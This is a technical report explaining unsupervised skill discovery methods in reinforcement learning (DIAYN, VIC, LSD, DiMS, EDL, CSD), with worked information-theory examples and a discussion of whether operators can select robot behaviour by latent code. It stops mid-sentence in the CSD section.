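# Unsupervised skill discovery and choosing an agent's behaviour by latent code

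## Skills, latent codes and the case for choosing behaviour by code

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. Ordinarily, a designer specifies the task as a numerical reward, and the agent learns one behaviour that earns a lot of it. In skill discovery, the agent practises in its environment without being given a task and learns many behaviours. Each behaviour has a *latent code*, a number or vector given to the agent as an extra input. The agent switches behaviour when the code changes, without further training.

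Researchers have mostly wanted these behaviours as a head start on later tasks. But the *operator*, the person who decides what the trained agent should do, could also use the codes directly to choose its behaviour. This would be convenient, though the codes would not come with descriptions of the behaviours they produce.

### States, actions and where a policy spends its time

A legged robot can walk, turn, hop or fall. Its *state* at any moment is a list of numbers giving its position, the tilt of its body, and the angle and speed of every joint. Its *action* is the set of forces that its motors apply next. A *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule for picking the action. It assigns a probability to each action a in a given state s, and is usually a neural network. After each action the robot enters a new state and, in ordinary reinforcement learning, receives a *reward*, which is a single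 number. A designer who wants the robot to walk might reward forward speed.

The standard aim is to find a policy that maximises expected discounted future reward (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*). Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future.

For skills it often helps to ignore the actions and ask only where a policy spends its time. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted *state occupancy* of a policy as

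ρ(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the probability that the robot is in state s at time t. The factor in front makes the shares add up to one. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot stays upright for ten steps, then falls and lies still for good. The upright states get 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of the occupancy, about 65%, and the states on the ground get the other 35%. With γ at 0.99 the later steps weigh more, and the upright share drops to about 10%.

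A policy's occupancy determines its score on any reward that depends only on the state, because the discounted return, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the average reward under the occupancy. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each upright step and 0 for each step on the ground, it scores 0.65 with γ at 0.9. However, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, several policies can share one occupancy. Occupancy therefore summarises a behaviour without fully describing how the robot moves.

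### What a skill is

With the latent code z as an extra input, the policy becomes π(a | s, z). During training, the computer draws a value of z at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the DIAYN method, defines a *skill* as the policy with z held at one value. If the robot has four codes, one neural network produces all four skills.

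The set of codes can also be larger. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) allow the code to be one of n values, a string of n binary digits (2ⁿ possible codes) or a point in a continuous space (infinitely many). They expect nearby codes in a continuous space to produce similar policies.

The code number assigned to a behaviour is arbitrary. Shuffling the labels on four equally likely codes doesn't change the value of the usual training objectives, so hopping could easily be code 3 in one training run and code 1 in the next. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of methods for learning behaviours that last many steps, notes that inferring the code from behaviour in this way enforces only that different codes are separable. Any further meaning a code has must come from a source other than this objective.

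A latent code differs from more familiar ways of specifying behaviour mainly in that the policy can act on it immediately, but a person doesn't know what it does until they watch the robot or work it out some other way. A *goal* is a state or set of states to reach, such as standing by the door. It has a meaning before training starts, and anyone can check whether the robot reached it. A *reward function* assigns a score to states or actions. It produces no behaviour until learning or planning finds one that scores well, and quite different behaviours may score equally. A *text instruction* such as "walk to the door" is meaningful to the person who types it, but the robot needs another component to turn the words into movement.

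It is also unclear how a robot could fail at code 3 in the way that it can fail to reach a goal or carry out an instruction. It can only behave differently from how it behaved under code 3 before.

A skill most closely resembles an *option*, the standard building block of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy chooses among longer courses of action and lower-level policies carry them out. Sutton and colleagues define an option as a policy together with an initiation set (the states in which it may start) and a termination condition (the probability of stopping in each state). In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, the option may start only where there is a door, and it ends once the door is open. A skill alone has only the policy, so someone or something else must decide when it is safe to switch a code on and when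 to switch it off. Klissarov and colleagues note that many methods simply assume that every option can start anywhere and stops after a fixed number of steps.

Authors differ in how they use these words. Gregor and colleagues use "option" for what this report calls a skill with a stopping action. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2020), in *End-to-end learning of reusable skills through intrinsic motivation*, define a skill by the region of states it moves the agent toward, so they use "skill" and "goal" interchangeably. Others call the code itself the skill.

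### Entropy and mutual information

Most early methods train the robot to visit states that depend on the code, and they measure this dependence with two quantities from information theory.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a code Z that takes value z with probability p(z), it is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z). Four equally likely codes have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. In base 2, the same entropy is 2 bits.

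*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For states S and codes Z,

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty about the code that remains once an observer has seen a state. If walking, turning, hopping and falling each have their own code, and every state gives away which of them is under way, nothing remains uncertain and the mutual information is the full 1.39 nats. If the robot does the same thing whatever the code, seeing a state is no help and the mutual information is 0.

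In an intermediate case, code 1 makes the robot walk, code 2 makes it turn, and codes 3 and 4 both make it fall over immediately. An observer who sees the robot walking or turning knows the code. An observer who sees it on the ground still has two candidates, which is ln 2 = 0.69 nats of uncertainty. That happens half the time, so H(Z | S) is 0.35 nats and the mutual information is 1.04 nats. Raising e to that power gives 2.8, which can be read as the effective number of distinguishable behaviours. It is slightly below 3 because the robot spends half its practice falling, so the three behaviours are not equally frequent.

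Gregor and colleagues work through a similar case with three codes, two of which always end in the same state, and count this as two real options. Behaviour is most varied when the agent uses the lone code half the time and divides the other half between the duplicates in any proportion, which gives ln 2 nats.

This quantity also equals H(S) − H(S | Z), which is high when the robot visits a wide range of states overall but each code keeps to a narrow part of that range. Belikov (2026) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial and research agenda, that guessing a code from a state is an ordinary classification problem, whereas modelling the distribution of states is much harder, especially when the states are camera images. Many methods therefore train a *discriminator*, a network that guesses the code from the states.

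### From empowerment to Variational Intrinsic Control

The idea of rewarding an agent for having distinguishable effects is older than skill discovery. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a task-independent measure of how well placed an animal or machine is. They defined *empowerment* as the largest mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the agent's sensor reading at the end of the sequence, over all ways of choosing the actions. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent in the middle of a small grid can step to any of four neighbouring cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits, the same as for four perfectly distinguishable codes. A robot on its feet would normally have more empowerment than the same robot on its back.

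Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, motivate the measure with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because being prepared is good. Empowerment is meant to capture that preference. It scores a situation by what the agent could do there, whether or not the agent ever does it.

Two changes turned this score into a way of learning skills. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to estimate empowerment in larger problems, but their agent still committed to its whole sequence of actions in advance. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra replaced the sequence with a policy that takes a code as input and reacts to each new state. This makes a large difference when the environment is unpredictable. On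 a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms and random pushes, agents that observed the state before each step could reliably reach the equivalent of about 46 distinct end states in 25 steps, compared with about 5 for agents that fixed their actions in advance.

In Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the agent picks a code, acts until it stops, and is rewarded according to how well an inference network can identify the code from the final state. In a small grid world with 30 equally likely codes, the agent earned close to ln 30, or 3.4, when the network identified the code confidently and correctly, and far less when its prediction was wrong. The agent learned to reach different places with different codes.

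VIC had worked with simple linear functions, but it failed with neural networks until the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. It also discouraged exploration, because the inference network is inaccurate in states it has never seen and the agent therefore receives little reward for visiting them. DIAYN later applied the approach to simulated robots, which learned behaviours such as walking, hopping, flipping and falling over. It practises all its codes equally often, whereas VIC came to favour a handful.

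### The case for codes as controls

Several researchers' remarks suggest using codes at run time. Gregor and colleagues imagined a planner that would only need to choose a neighbourhood of codes with similar enough consequences. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues wrote that picking the skill that earns the most reward is often enough to do well on a task. Klissarov and colleagues argue that people can follow and correct a robot that makes decisions such as "reach the stairs", whereas a stream of joint forces would tell them very little. They add that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour.

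Put together, these suggest an argument. What follows is a reconstruction, and not a position that any of these authors defends as a whole:

1. Each code produces its own behaviour.
2. The behaviour that the operator wants is among them.
3. The operator can find its code.
4. The code keeps producing that behaviour in new conditions.

If all of these premises hold, the operator gets the wanted behaviour by setting z, without retraining. A set of skills can satisfy any one premise while failing another.

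**Each code produces its own behaviour.** This is false if two codes do the same thing, like the two falling codes above, or if one code does different things on different occasions. Less obviously, the codes may differ only in ways nobody cares about. Four codes that make the robot stand still and hold one foot at four slightly different heights reach the full 1.39 nats if the discriminator can detect the height. Belikov describes a robot that waves its arms in patterns that are easy to classify. Whether such codes satisfy the premise depends on what counts as a behaviour, and an operator will probably want a stricter standard than whether a discriminator can tell the codes apart.

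**The wanted behaviour is among the learned skills.** This premise can fail even when the skills are very distinct. In the DIAYN experiments, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many kinds of curve but never in a straight line, so the premise would have been false for an operator who wanted a straight line. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that skills which maximise mutual information do not, in general, include an optimal policy for every possible reward, however many skills the agent learns. But the premise requires only the behaviours that operators will ask for, so it may hold for one operator and fail for another using the same robot.

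**The operator can find its code.** An operator with four codes can try them all. A code of 20 binary digits has just over a million possible values, and watching each one for ten seconds would take about four months. The premise is false if the right code exists but the operator has no practical way to reach it, or reaches it and does not recognise it. Picking the skill with the highest reward avoids the watching, but it assumes that the operator can write down a reward for what they want. *Behavioural foundation models*, pretrained controllers that compute a code from a reward, a goal or a demonstration, similarly require the operator to supply one of these. Adding codes may make it more likely that one of them produces the wanted behaviour, as the previous premise requires, but it can easily make that code harder to find.

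Choosing behaviour by code assumes that a code keeps producing the same behaviour in new conditions. But training maximises mutual information only in the training environment, with its particular floor, friction and robot weight. On ice or under a load, the walking code might make the robot fall or turn. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a ready-made door-opening skill may fail but a more flexible policy would cope. Switching between skills can also create new conditions. If the robot always began its turning episodes from a standing position, an operator who switches from the hopping code to the turning code in mid-air starts the turning skill in a state where it may never have practised. An option's initiation set could rule out that switch, but a bare code has no initiation set.

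## Distinguishability: making each code produce its own behaviour

An operator who wants to choose behaviour by code needs each code to produce a different behaviour. DIAYN trains for this by rewarding the policy at each step where a discriminator can identify the current code. Many later methods reuse this reward or try to fix its flaws, so it is worth deriving in full.

### The objective

Eysenbach and colleagues built DIAYN on three ideas. First, the code should determine which states the agent visits. Second, an observer should recognise the skill from those states rather than from the actions, because some actions have no visible effect. For example, someone watching a robot arm hold a cup can't tell how hard it is squeezing. Third, each skill should act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

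With A for the actions, and S, Z, H and I as before, they maximise

F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S).

The first term is the mutual information from before, which the paper's prose once misprints as I(A; Z). The second term, H[A | S], is the entropy of the actions in a given state when all the skills are mixed together. The last term subtracts the information the actions give about the code beyond what the state gives, so the agent gains nothing by signalling its code through actions alone.

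Both mutual-information terms are differences of entropies: I(S; Z) = H[Z] − H[Z | S], and I(A; Z | S) = H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z]. After substitution H[A | S] cancels, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z].

This version is easier to train on. H[Z] depends only on how the computer draws the codes, and is largest when it draws them all equally often. H[Z | S] should be small, so that the code can be inferred from the states. H[A | S, Z] is the randomness of each skill's actions, and should be large.

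The middle term causes the difficulty. Computing it exactly requires p(z | s), the true probability that code z is running when the robot is in state s, and that would mean summing over every state and skill. DIAYN uses a discriminator's estimate, q(z | s), in its place. For any q, the average of ln q(z | s) is at most the average of ln p(z | s), and the two are equal only when the estimate is correct. This gives a lower bound on the objective:

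F ≥ H[A | S, Z] + E[ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)],

where E is the average over codes and the states they lead to. Suppose two skills visit a state equally often, so that the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. A discriminator that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has an average log probability of −1.20 there, compared with −0.69 for a correct one. On average, then, a bad discriminator makes skills look less distinguishable than they are, never more.

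### The reward with four skills

The expression inside the brackets becomes the reward that the policy receives at every step:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).

With four equally likely codes, −ln p(z) is ln 4, or 1.39. If the discriminator gives the running code a probability of 0.25, which is no better than chance, the reward is 0. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 1.28, and certainty gives the maximum of 1.39. The reward can also be negative, as when a probability of 0.1 gives −0.92. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) uses the average reward to estimate the effective number of skills. An average of 1.28 corresponds to e^1.28, or 3.6 skills out of four.

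Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term −ln p(z), even though it is the same for every code, because episodes can end early. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so without this term a one-legged hopper would lose reward at almost every step and could do best by falling over at once to end the episode. With the term, the hopper gains reward at every step where the discriminator does better than chance.

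### The training loop

DIAYN trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that pays a bonus for random actions. The bonus is the action entropy multiplied by a weight α, which the researchers set to 0.1. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws a code for the episode, with every code equally likely.
2. At each step the policy picks an action based on the state and the code, and the discriminator's estimate for the visited state sets the reward.
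3. Soft actor-critic adjusts the policy to earn more reward and entropy bonus.
4. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts the discriminator to give more probability to the code that was actually running.

At first all the codes produce much the same twitching, and the rewards are close to zero. Then, perhaps by chance, code 2 tips the robot to the left slightly more often than the others. The discriminator learns this pattern, so leftward states begin to earn reward under code 2, and the policy learns to tip the robot further left when given that code. The process stops by itself once the discriminator recognises code 2 with near certainty, because tipping further then earns almost no extra reward.

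The policy and the discriminator cooperate, since both do better when the codes are easier to recognise. Strouse and colleagues compare this to sending a message, where the policy encodes the latent code in its movements and the discriminator decodes it. Eysenbach and colleagues credit the cooperation for DIAYN's stability, and report that changing the random seed made little difference to the skills.

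Skills don't have to differ at every moment. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. All its skills had to pass through the hallway, where the discriminator could not tell them apart. Because the policy maximises reward over the whole episode, it still learned skills that left the hallway and spread out in the room.

Like VIC, DIAYN discourages exploration, because its discriminator predicts poorly in unfamiliar states. To counter this, Strouse and colleagues' DISDAIN trains several discriminators and gives the policy a bonus when they disagree. The bonus is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. If one of two discriminators assigns all its probability to code 1 and the other assigns all of it to code 2, the bonus is ln 2, or 0.69. If both assign 50% to each code, the bonus is zero, because they agree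 that the two skills overlap and more data won't help. The bonus increased the number of skills learned in a four-room grid world and across 57 Atari games.

### Why every code gets equal practice

DIAYN always draws its codes equally often, whereas Variational Intrinsic Control can learn how often to use each one. Learning the distribution could reduce the practice time wasted on duplicate codes, but it creates a feedback loop. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried it, their update made each code's share of practice proportional to e raised to its average ln q(z | s). Suppose the discriminator gives three of four codes a probability of 0.9, and gives only 0.25 to the fourth, which has no clear behaviour yet. The first three codes get about 30.5% of the practice each and the fourth gets 8.5%. The fourth code gets the least practice even though it needs the most, so it can easily fall further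 behind. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after Robert Merton's term for the way well-known scientists attract further credit.

In the DIAYN experiments, learning the distribution cut the effective number of codes in use from 50 to about 5. This evidence has two weaknesses. The baseline labelled VIC was DIAYN with a learned distribution, although Gregor and colleagues had themselves used a fixed one in their 30-code grid world. The measure also captures only how evenly the algorithm draws the codes, so a fixed uniform distribution over 50 codes scores 50 even if all the skills are identical. A better test used 600 imitation tasks, in which the algorithm picked the skill most likely to have produced a given trajectory. Skills trained with a learned distribution matched the trajectories less closely than DIAYN's did.

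In theory, practising every code equally often can slightly lower the maximum mutual information between codes and outcomes. If a robot has four codes but can reach only three distinguishable outcomes, two codes must share an outcome, which limits the mutual information to 1.04 nats. Using the three outcomes equally would give ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that a uniform distribution over finitely many codes can lose information, but that one over a continuous range does not. In this example, a continuous range would let the policy assign a third of the codes to each outcome.

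Eysenbach and colleagues analyse the full objective on an N-by-N grid with two skills whose codes get equal practice. They show that it is optimal, or nearly so, for one skill to wander uniformly over the top half and the other over the bottom half. In their main text they call this even split the unique optimum, but the result they prove in the appendix is weaker. The split is one of several optima without the entropy bonus, and its score is within ln 4 / (2N) of the best possible when the bonus has full weight.

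The entropy bonus favours an even division. The discriminator would be right every time with any two regions that don't overlap, even if each skill stayed in a single cell next to the other's. But a skill with a larger region can move in all four directions at random, except along the border, where it has to avoid crossing into the other skill's region. The paper counts this restriction as a loss of a quarter of ln 4, or 0.35 nats, in each border cell. On a 10-by-10 grid split into two halves, each skill spends a fifth of its time along the border, for an average loss of 0.07. If one skill had a single row and the other had nine, the first would always be at the border and the average loss would rise to 0.19. The entropy bonus also favours short borders, so in a building with two rooms DIAYN would tend to put the border at the doorway.

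### What the simulated robots learned

On simple control problems, DIAYN found several solutions to the same task. Some skills balanced a pole at different points along a track, while others rocked back and forth as they balanced it. The researchers then applied DIAYN to three simulated bodies: the one-legged hopper, the four-legged ant and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

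The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. The ant learned to walk in curves, jump, flip onto its back and rotate on the spot, but it did not learn to walk straight. Falling over can earn as much reward as any other skill, because a robot on the ground is easy to tell from one on its feet.

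Eysenbach and colleagues also scored the skills on the standard task for each body, which is to move forward quickly. Some half-cheetah and hopper skills scored well even though training never used the task reward. But the hopper's task also rewards staying upright, so skills that hopped or merely stood for a whole episode scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained on the task typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. An ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000 for the same reason, and none of the learned ant skills scored higher than that.

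For each robot, the researchers then picked the skill with the highest task reward, copied its network weights, and continued training on the task. Averaged over five runs, all three robots learned faster than they did from random weights. The comparison left out the steps spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a reward needs negligible resources or is justified by reusing the skills on many tasks. The method also needed a reward function to find the best skill and ended with a newly trained policy, so the result is better evidence that skills speed up later training than that codes can be used to choose an agent's behaviour.

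Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, later found that the method of choosing a skill matters too. DIAYN did noticeably better when they tried every skill from the initial state than it had in an earlier benchmark, which switched skills in the middle of an episode.

### Discrete, continuous and mixture codes

The original DIAYN experiments used *discrete* codes, which make every wrong guess equally wrong. If code 1 is running, putting all the probability on code 2 is no better than putting it on code 50. This encourages every skill to differ from every other. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, chose 100 discrete codes for a four-legged robot partly because people can access them more easily.

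A longer list of codes leaves out fewer behaviours but is harder to learn from scratch. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start with a short list and lengthen it whenever a decoder, their version of the discriminator, identifies the current codes well enough. A single agent learned many more behaviours this way than with a fixed list.

With a *continuous* code, such as a pair of numbers, the discriminator can output a single guess μ(s), and Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, show that under a common assumption (a normal distribution with unit variance) the reward becomes

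r = −½ ‖z − μ(s)‖² + constant.

If the code is (1, 0), the squared-error term is only 0.025 for a guess of (0.8, 0.1) but 2 for a guess of (−1, 0). Confusing neighbouring codes adds little error, so neighbours can behave alike, and an operator could hope to adjust a behaviour gradually by changing the code slightly. But continuous codes have been harder to train. Gregor and colleagues found that only some of their runs with continuous codes succeeded, and *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) notes that having infinitely many skills doesn't always lead to better performance.

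Ma and colleagues argue that both choices are too restrictive, because unrelated behaviours must share a code once a list runs out, and quite different behaviours can come to overlap in a single cloud of continuous codes. Their method, DiMS, combines the two in a *Gaussian mixture*. One part of the code, y, selects a cluster, and another, z, is a point drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around that cluster's centre. A third part, w, moves the centres. DiMS learns where to put the clusters while the robot practises, by training one network to map states to codes and another to reconstruct the states from the codes.

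The policy in DiMS earns reward for reaching states that the first network associates with its z. The published formula has a minus sign that would penalize reaching those states, contrary to the paper's description. The policy also earns a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states, and this bonus shrinks during training. In a two-dimensional maze with a narrow central corridor, changing w moved the clusters from room to room, including rooms that are hard to reach.

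On a benchmark of 12 tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, DiMS had the best overall result of the 11 methods that Ma and colleagues compared. With each method, the agent trained for two million steps without a reward, tried out skills on the task for 4,000 steps, and then trained the best skill for another 96,000. Replacing the mixture with discrete codes lowered the score, but DiMS did slightly worse on the walker than an earlier method with continuous codes, possibly because the walker has fewer behaviours to learn and the richer code hinders later training.

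The benchmark scores a skill after further training, so its scores give little evidence of whether a person could use the codes directly. A mixture would appeal to an operator because they could choose a kind of behaviour first and then a variation on it. This would work only if the clusters matched distinctions that people care about, and DiMS doesn't train for this.

### Skills that differ by a small angle

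If a half-cheetah has two skills that run in opposite directions, the discriminator soon identifies them with near certainty, and each step earns a reward close to ln 2, or 0.69. Two skills that stand still, one with a knee bent at 10 degrees and the other at 20, also earn close to 0.69 per step, because the discriminator can distinguish them just as easily by knee angle.

The discriminator can be correct even when behaviours differ only slightly. Park and colleagues point out that mutual information stays the same under any rescaling or other reversible transformation of the state. It measures whether a difference is detectable, so making a detectable difference larger doesn't increase it. Holding a pose is also much easier to learn than running, so training tends to find poses first. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) gives the example of a robot that lifts an arm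 by 9 cm or 10 cm depending on the code. In one of the paper's experiments, the robot turned clockwise in seemingly the same way whatever the code.

Eysenbach and colleagues used action entropy to keep skills from differing only by a slight change in pose. If a skill has to act randomly, the agent's knee will shake, and two skills with very similar poses will get mixed up. For the skills to stay recognisable, their poses have to differ more.

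Suppose the knee angle varies around its target by a standard deviation of 1 degree. Two poses 10 degrees apart are then almost impossible to confuse. If more random actions raise the standard deviation to 10 degrees, the discriminator gives the right code a probability of only 0.62 when the knee is exactly on target, and the reward there drops from 0.69 to 0.22. The policy can recover nearly all of the reward without starting to walk. Moving the two poses 30 degrees apart brings the probability back to 0.99 and the reward to 0.68. Entropy therefore pushes the skills apart only until they differ by a few times the standard deviation.

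Making the agent act more randomly helps only up to a point. When Eysenbach and colleagues varied the entropy weight for a point moving in a box, a moderate increase made the skills visit more varied states, but a further increase made them hard to tell apart.

Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, observed nearly this hard case. They trained DIAYN on the half-cheetah with 50 codes and the same entropy weight of 0.1, and showed six skills frozen in different poses. Random actions made the cheetahs shake around these poses, but the discriminator still identified the skills with over 90% accuracy. If the discriminator also gave the right code a probability of 0.9, these skills would earn 3.81 out of a possible 3.91.

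Few of the other skills moved much. Over 1,000 steps, the middle half of the half-cheetah's skills finished between 0.1 units behind the start and 0.3 units ahead, although the best one covered about 77. No ant skill got further than about 0.3 units on average, whereas an ant trained to run would cover hundreds. Park and colleagues likewise found that DIAYN with continuous codes taught the ant only to pose. It is unclear why the original ants walked and these did not, but Klemsdal and colleagues' changes to a few details of the algorithm may partly explain it.

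Cui and colleagues tested how the discriminator's inputs affect the skills learned by a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With a DIAYN-style discriminator that received the full state, including joint angles, reward rose fastest, but in most of the skills the robot stood still in different poses. The skills covered 22.2% of the range of body velocities and tilts that the researchers measured. When the discriminator received only velocities and tilt, coverage was 49.6%. The researchers also tried three discriminators, for velocity, tilt and joints, and averaged their scores to get the reward. Skills that differed only in knee angle could then score well with only one of the three, and coverage reached 58.7%.

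The comparison probably overstates the failure somewhat, since the coverage measure ignores the joints and so does not count varied poses. Training also penalised torque and abrupt movements, which encourages standing still. When two sets of skills get the same discriminator reward, even a small penalty for moving favours the set that moves less. But an engineer would normally include such penalties for a real robot.

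Hiding the joint angles works because a person has decided that they don't matter. For a task in which the ant had to visit a series of points, Eysenbach and colleagues had similarly shown the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, and performance improved. But Park and colleagues note that the agent then ignores behaviours that don't show up in the chosen measurements. For example, an ant judged only on its position has no reason to learn to wave a leg. *Latent Skill Planning* instead adds noise to the discriminator's input, which hides small differences of every kind. Someone still has to choose how much noise to add, though, and a difference of one centimetre might matter a great deal to the operator of a surgical robot.

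Ji and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond DIAYN and its discriminator. They prove that when states are continuous, the information that skills carry can grow without limit while its benefit for a task stays arbitrarily small. For example, a robot that could hold its knee at 1,000 distinguishable angles within a single degree would reach 6.9 nats, five times as much as a robot that can walk in four directions, even though one degree of knee angle makes hardly any difference for most tasks.

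Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that mutual information mainly *assigns* behaviours to codes, and that the behaviours must come from another source. In DIAYN they come from random exploration, which may be enough for a point in a box but rarely gets a body with many joints to walk. Other methods draw them from recordings of human movement, task rewards or the rules of a game. Others, such as METRA, reward skills for reaching states that are many steps apart.

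## Distance: making skills differ by more than a detectable trace

Mutual information ignores the size of a difference, so a robot with two codes gains nothing by using them to reach spots a kilometre apart instead of a centimetre apart. If researchers want the robot to prefer the larger separation, they have to give the training algorithm a measure of the distance between states.

Different distance measures lead to different skills. Waving an arm, nudging a box and walking across a room can each count as a large change on one measure and a small one on another. Whoever picks the measure therefore influences, perhaps unintentionally, which behaviours the operator can later choose.

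### Why new places earn nothing

Distance matters partly because VIC and DIAYN, which train robots on mutual information, both discourage exploration. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a perfect discriminator would not fix this. With N equally likely codes, the robot earns a reward of ln N (2.30 for ten codes) in a familiar state that only one skill visits. In a state the robot has never visited, no data favour any code, so the paper assumes that each has a probability of 1/N, which makes the reward 0.

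A skill that leaves its usual region for somewhere new thus loses 2.30 in reward per step and gains nothing, at least until the discriminator learns to associate the new place with that skill. If the discriminator had an extra category for unfamiliar states, the reward in those states would tend to minus infinity.

Some methods instead maximise the other form of mutual information, H(S) − H(S | Z), but this doesn't solve the problem. Although H(S) is larger when the robot visits more states, these methods estimate it from the states that the current skills already visit. Campos and colleagues find that the rewards are the same, up to ln N in familiar states and 0 in new ones.

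Real networks don't follow this analysis exactly, because they also generalize to states outside their training data. In the researchers' own experiments, one form of discriminator extended its regions into unvisited parts of a maze. With the other, some skills had their highest reward in an unexplored place.

The skills nevertheless explored poorly. The maze had several rooms joined by narrow openings, and the agent was a point that sensed only its own position. It learned ten skills, each lasting 50 steps. With either form of mutual information, most skills stayed in the first room and got no further than an untrained policy acting at random. In a long corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left produced completely different skills, so the behaviours an operator could choose from would have depended on where the agent started training.

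Campos and colleagues propose separating exploration from skill learning. Their method, EDL, first collects states from all over the environment. It then trains one network to assign a code to each region and another to predict which states belong to each code. Finally, it trains the policy to reach the states predicted for its code. The reward no longer changes as the robot practises, so the robot gains no advantage by staying in familiar states.

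EDL covered a simple maze well, but its exploration algorithm failed in a maze with narrow openings, and the researchers had to supply a list of reachable positions. The policy also got stuck in dead ends, because its reward depended on the straight-line distance to a target, regardless of walls. The researchers needed another algorithm to get it out, and suggested that future work look for distances that reflect how states are connected.

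### Euclidean distance: LSD

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes distance part of the reward. It uses a network φ that maps each state to a point in the same space as the codes. Suppose that a discriminator guesses a continuous code from the displacement between the first and last states of an episode, Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). The squared-error reward then expands into three terms:

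−½ ‖z − Δ‖² = Δ · z − ½ ‖Δ‖² − ½ ‖z‖².

The first term rewards displacement in the direction of the code, the second penalises long displacements, and the third doesn't depend on what the robot does. LSD keeps only the first term, so a longer displacement in the code's direction always increases the reward.

On its own, this reward would be easy to inflate. The network could multiply all its outputs by a million while the robot stood still. LSD therefore requires that

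‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y,

where the right-hand side is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of state variables. A large displacement in the latent space is then possible only if the state itself changes a lot.

Discrete codes must also average to zero, so that identical skills earn no reward on average. Four such codes would be (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓) and its three rearrangements. If the codes were instead (1, 0, 0, 0) and its rearrangements, all four skills could lead to the same distant place and still earn a positive reward on average.

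With two-number codes, the simulated ant learned under LSD to walk far from its starting point in almost every direction, whereas under DIAYN it had only posed. LSD covered more ground than even a version of DIAYN whose discriminator received only the ant's position. On the ant and the half-cheetah, DIAYN's skills ended closer to their starting state than a random policy did. This makes sense because DIAYN rewards skills for being recognisable, and a robot that stands still is more predictable than one that moves erratically.

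LSD with 16 discrete codes produced a more varied set of skills on the ant: five for walking, six for rotating, three for posing and two for flipping over.

To reach a target state g with LSD, the operator simply uses the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) as the code. Park and colleagues tested this with a point agent trained in episodes of only ten steps. When goals lay within 10 units of the origin along each axis, both LSD and the better of two DIAYN variants always reached them. At a range of 80 units, LSD reached 92% of goals, compared with 15% for DIAYN. An LSD code stands for a direction, which the agent can keep following, whereas a DIAYN code stands for a place and is hard to extend to places outside the training area.

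Euclidean distance depends on the units used, which is a weakness. If a robot's position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, walking counts a hundred times as much. The researchers rescaled each state variable by how much it varied under a random policy, which is reasonable but still a design choice. Euclidean distance means very little for camera images, because a small robot crossing a room might change only a few pixels, while a flickering lamp changes them all.

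### Controllability: CSD

Euclidean distance also treats the robot's body and the objects around it alike. Moving an arm's gripper 30 cm counts as much as moving a nearby box 30 cm, but is much easier. LSD had learned to move objects in earlier tests, but only because the researchers had restricted it to the object's position.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replace the Euclidean distance with one that is larger for changes the robot rarely produces. Their method, CSD, trains a model to predict the next state from the current one. For each state s, the model gives an expected next state μ(s) and a spread Σ(s), and the distance is

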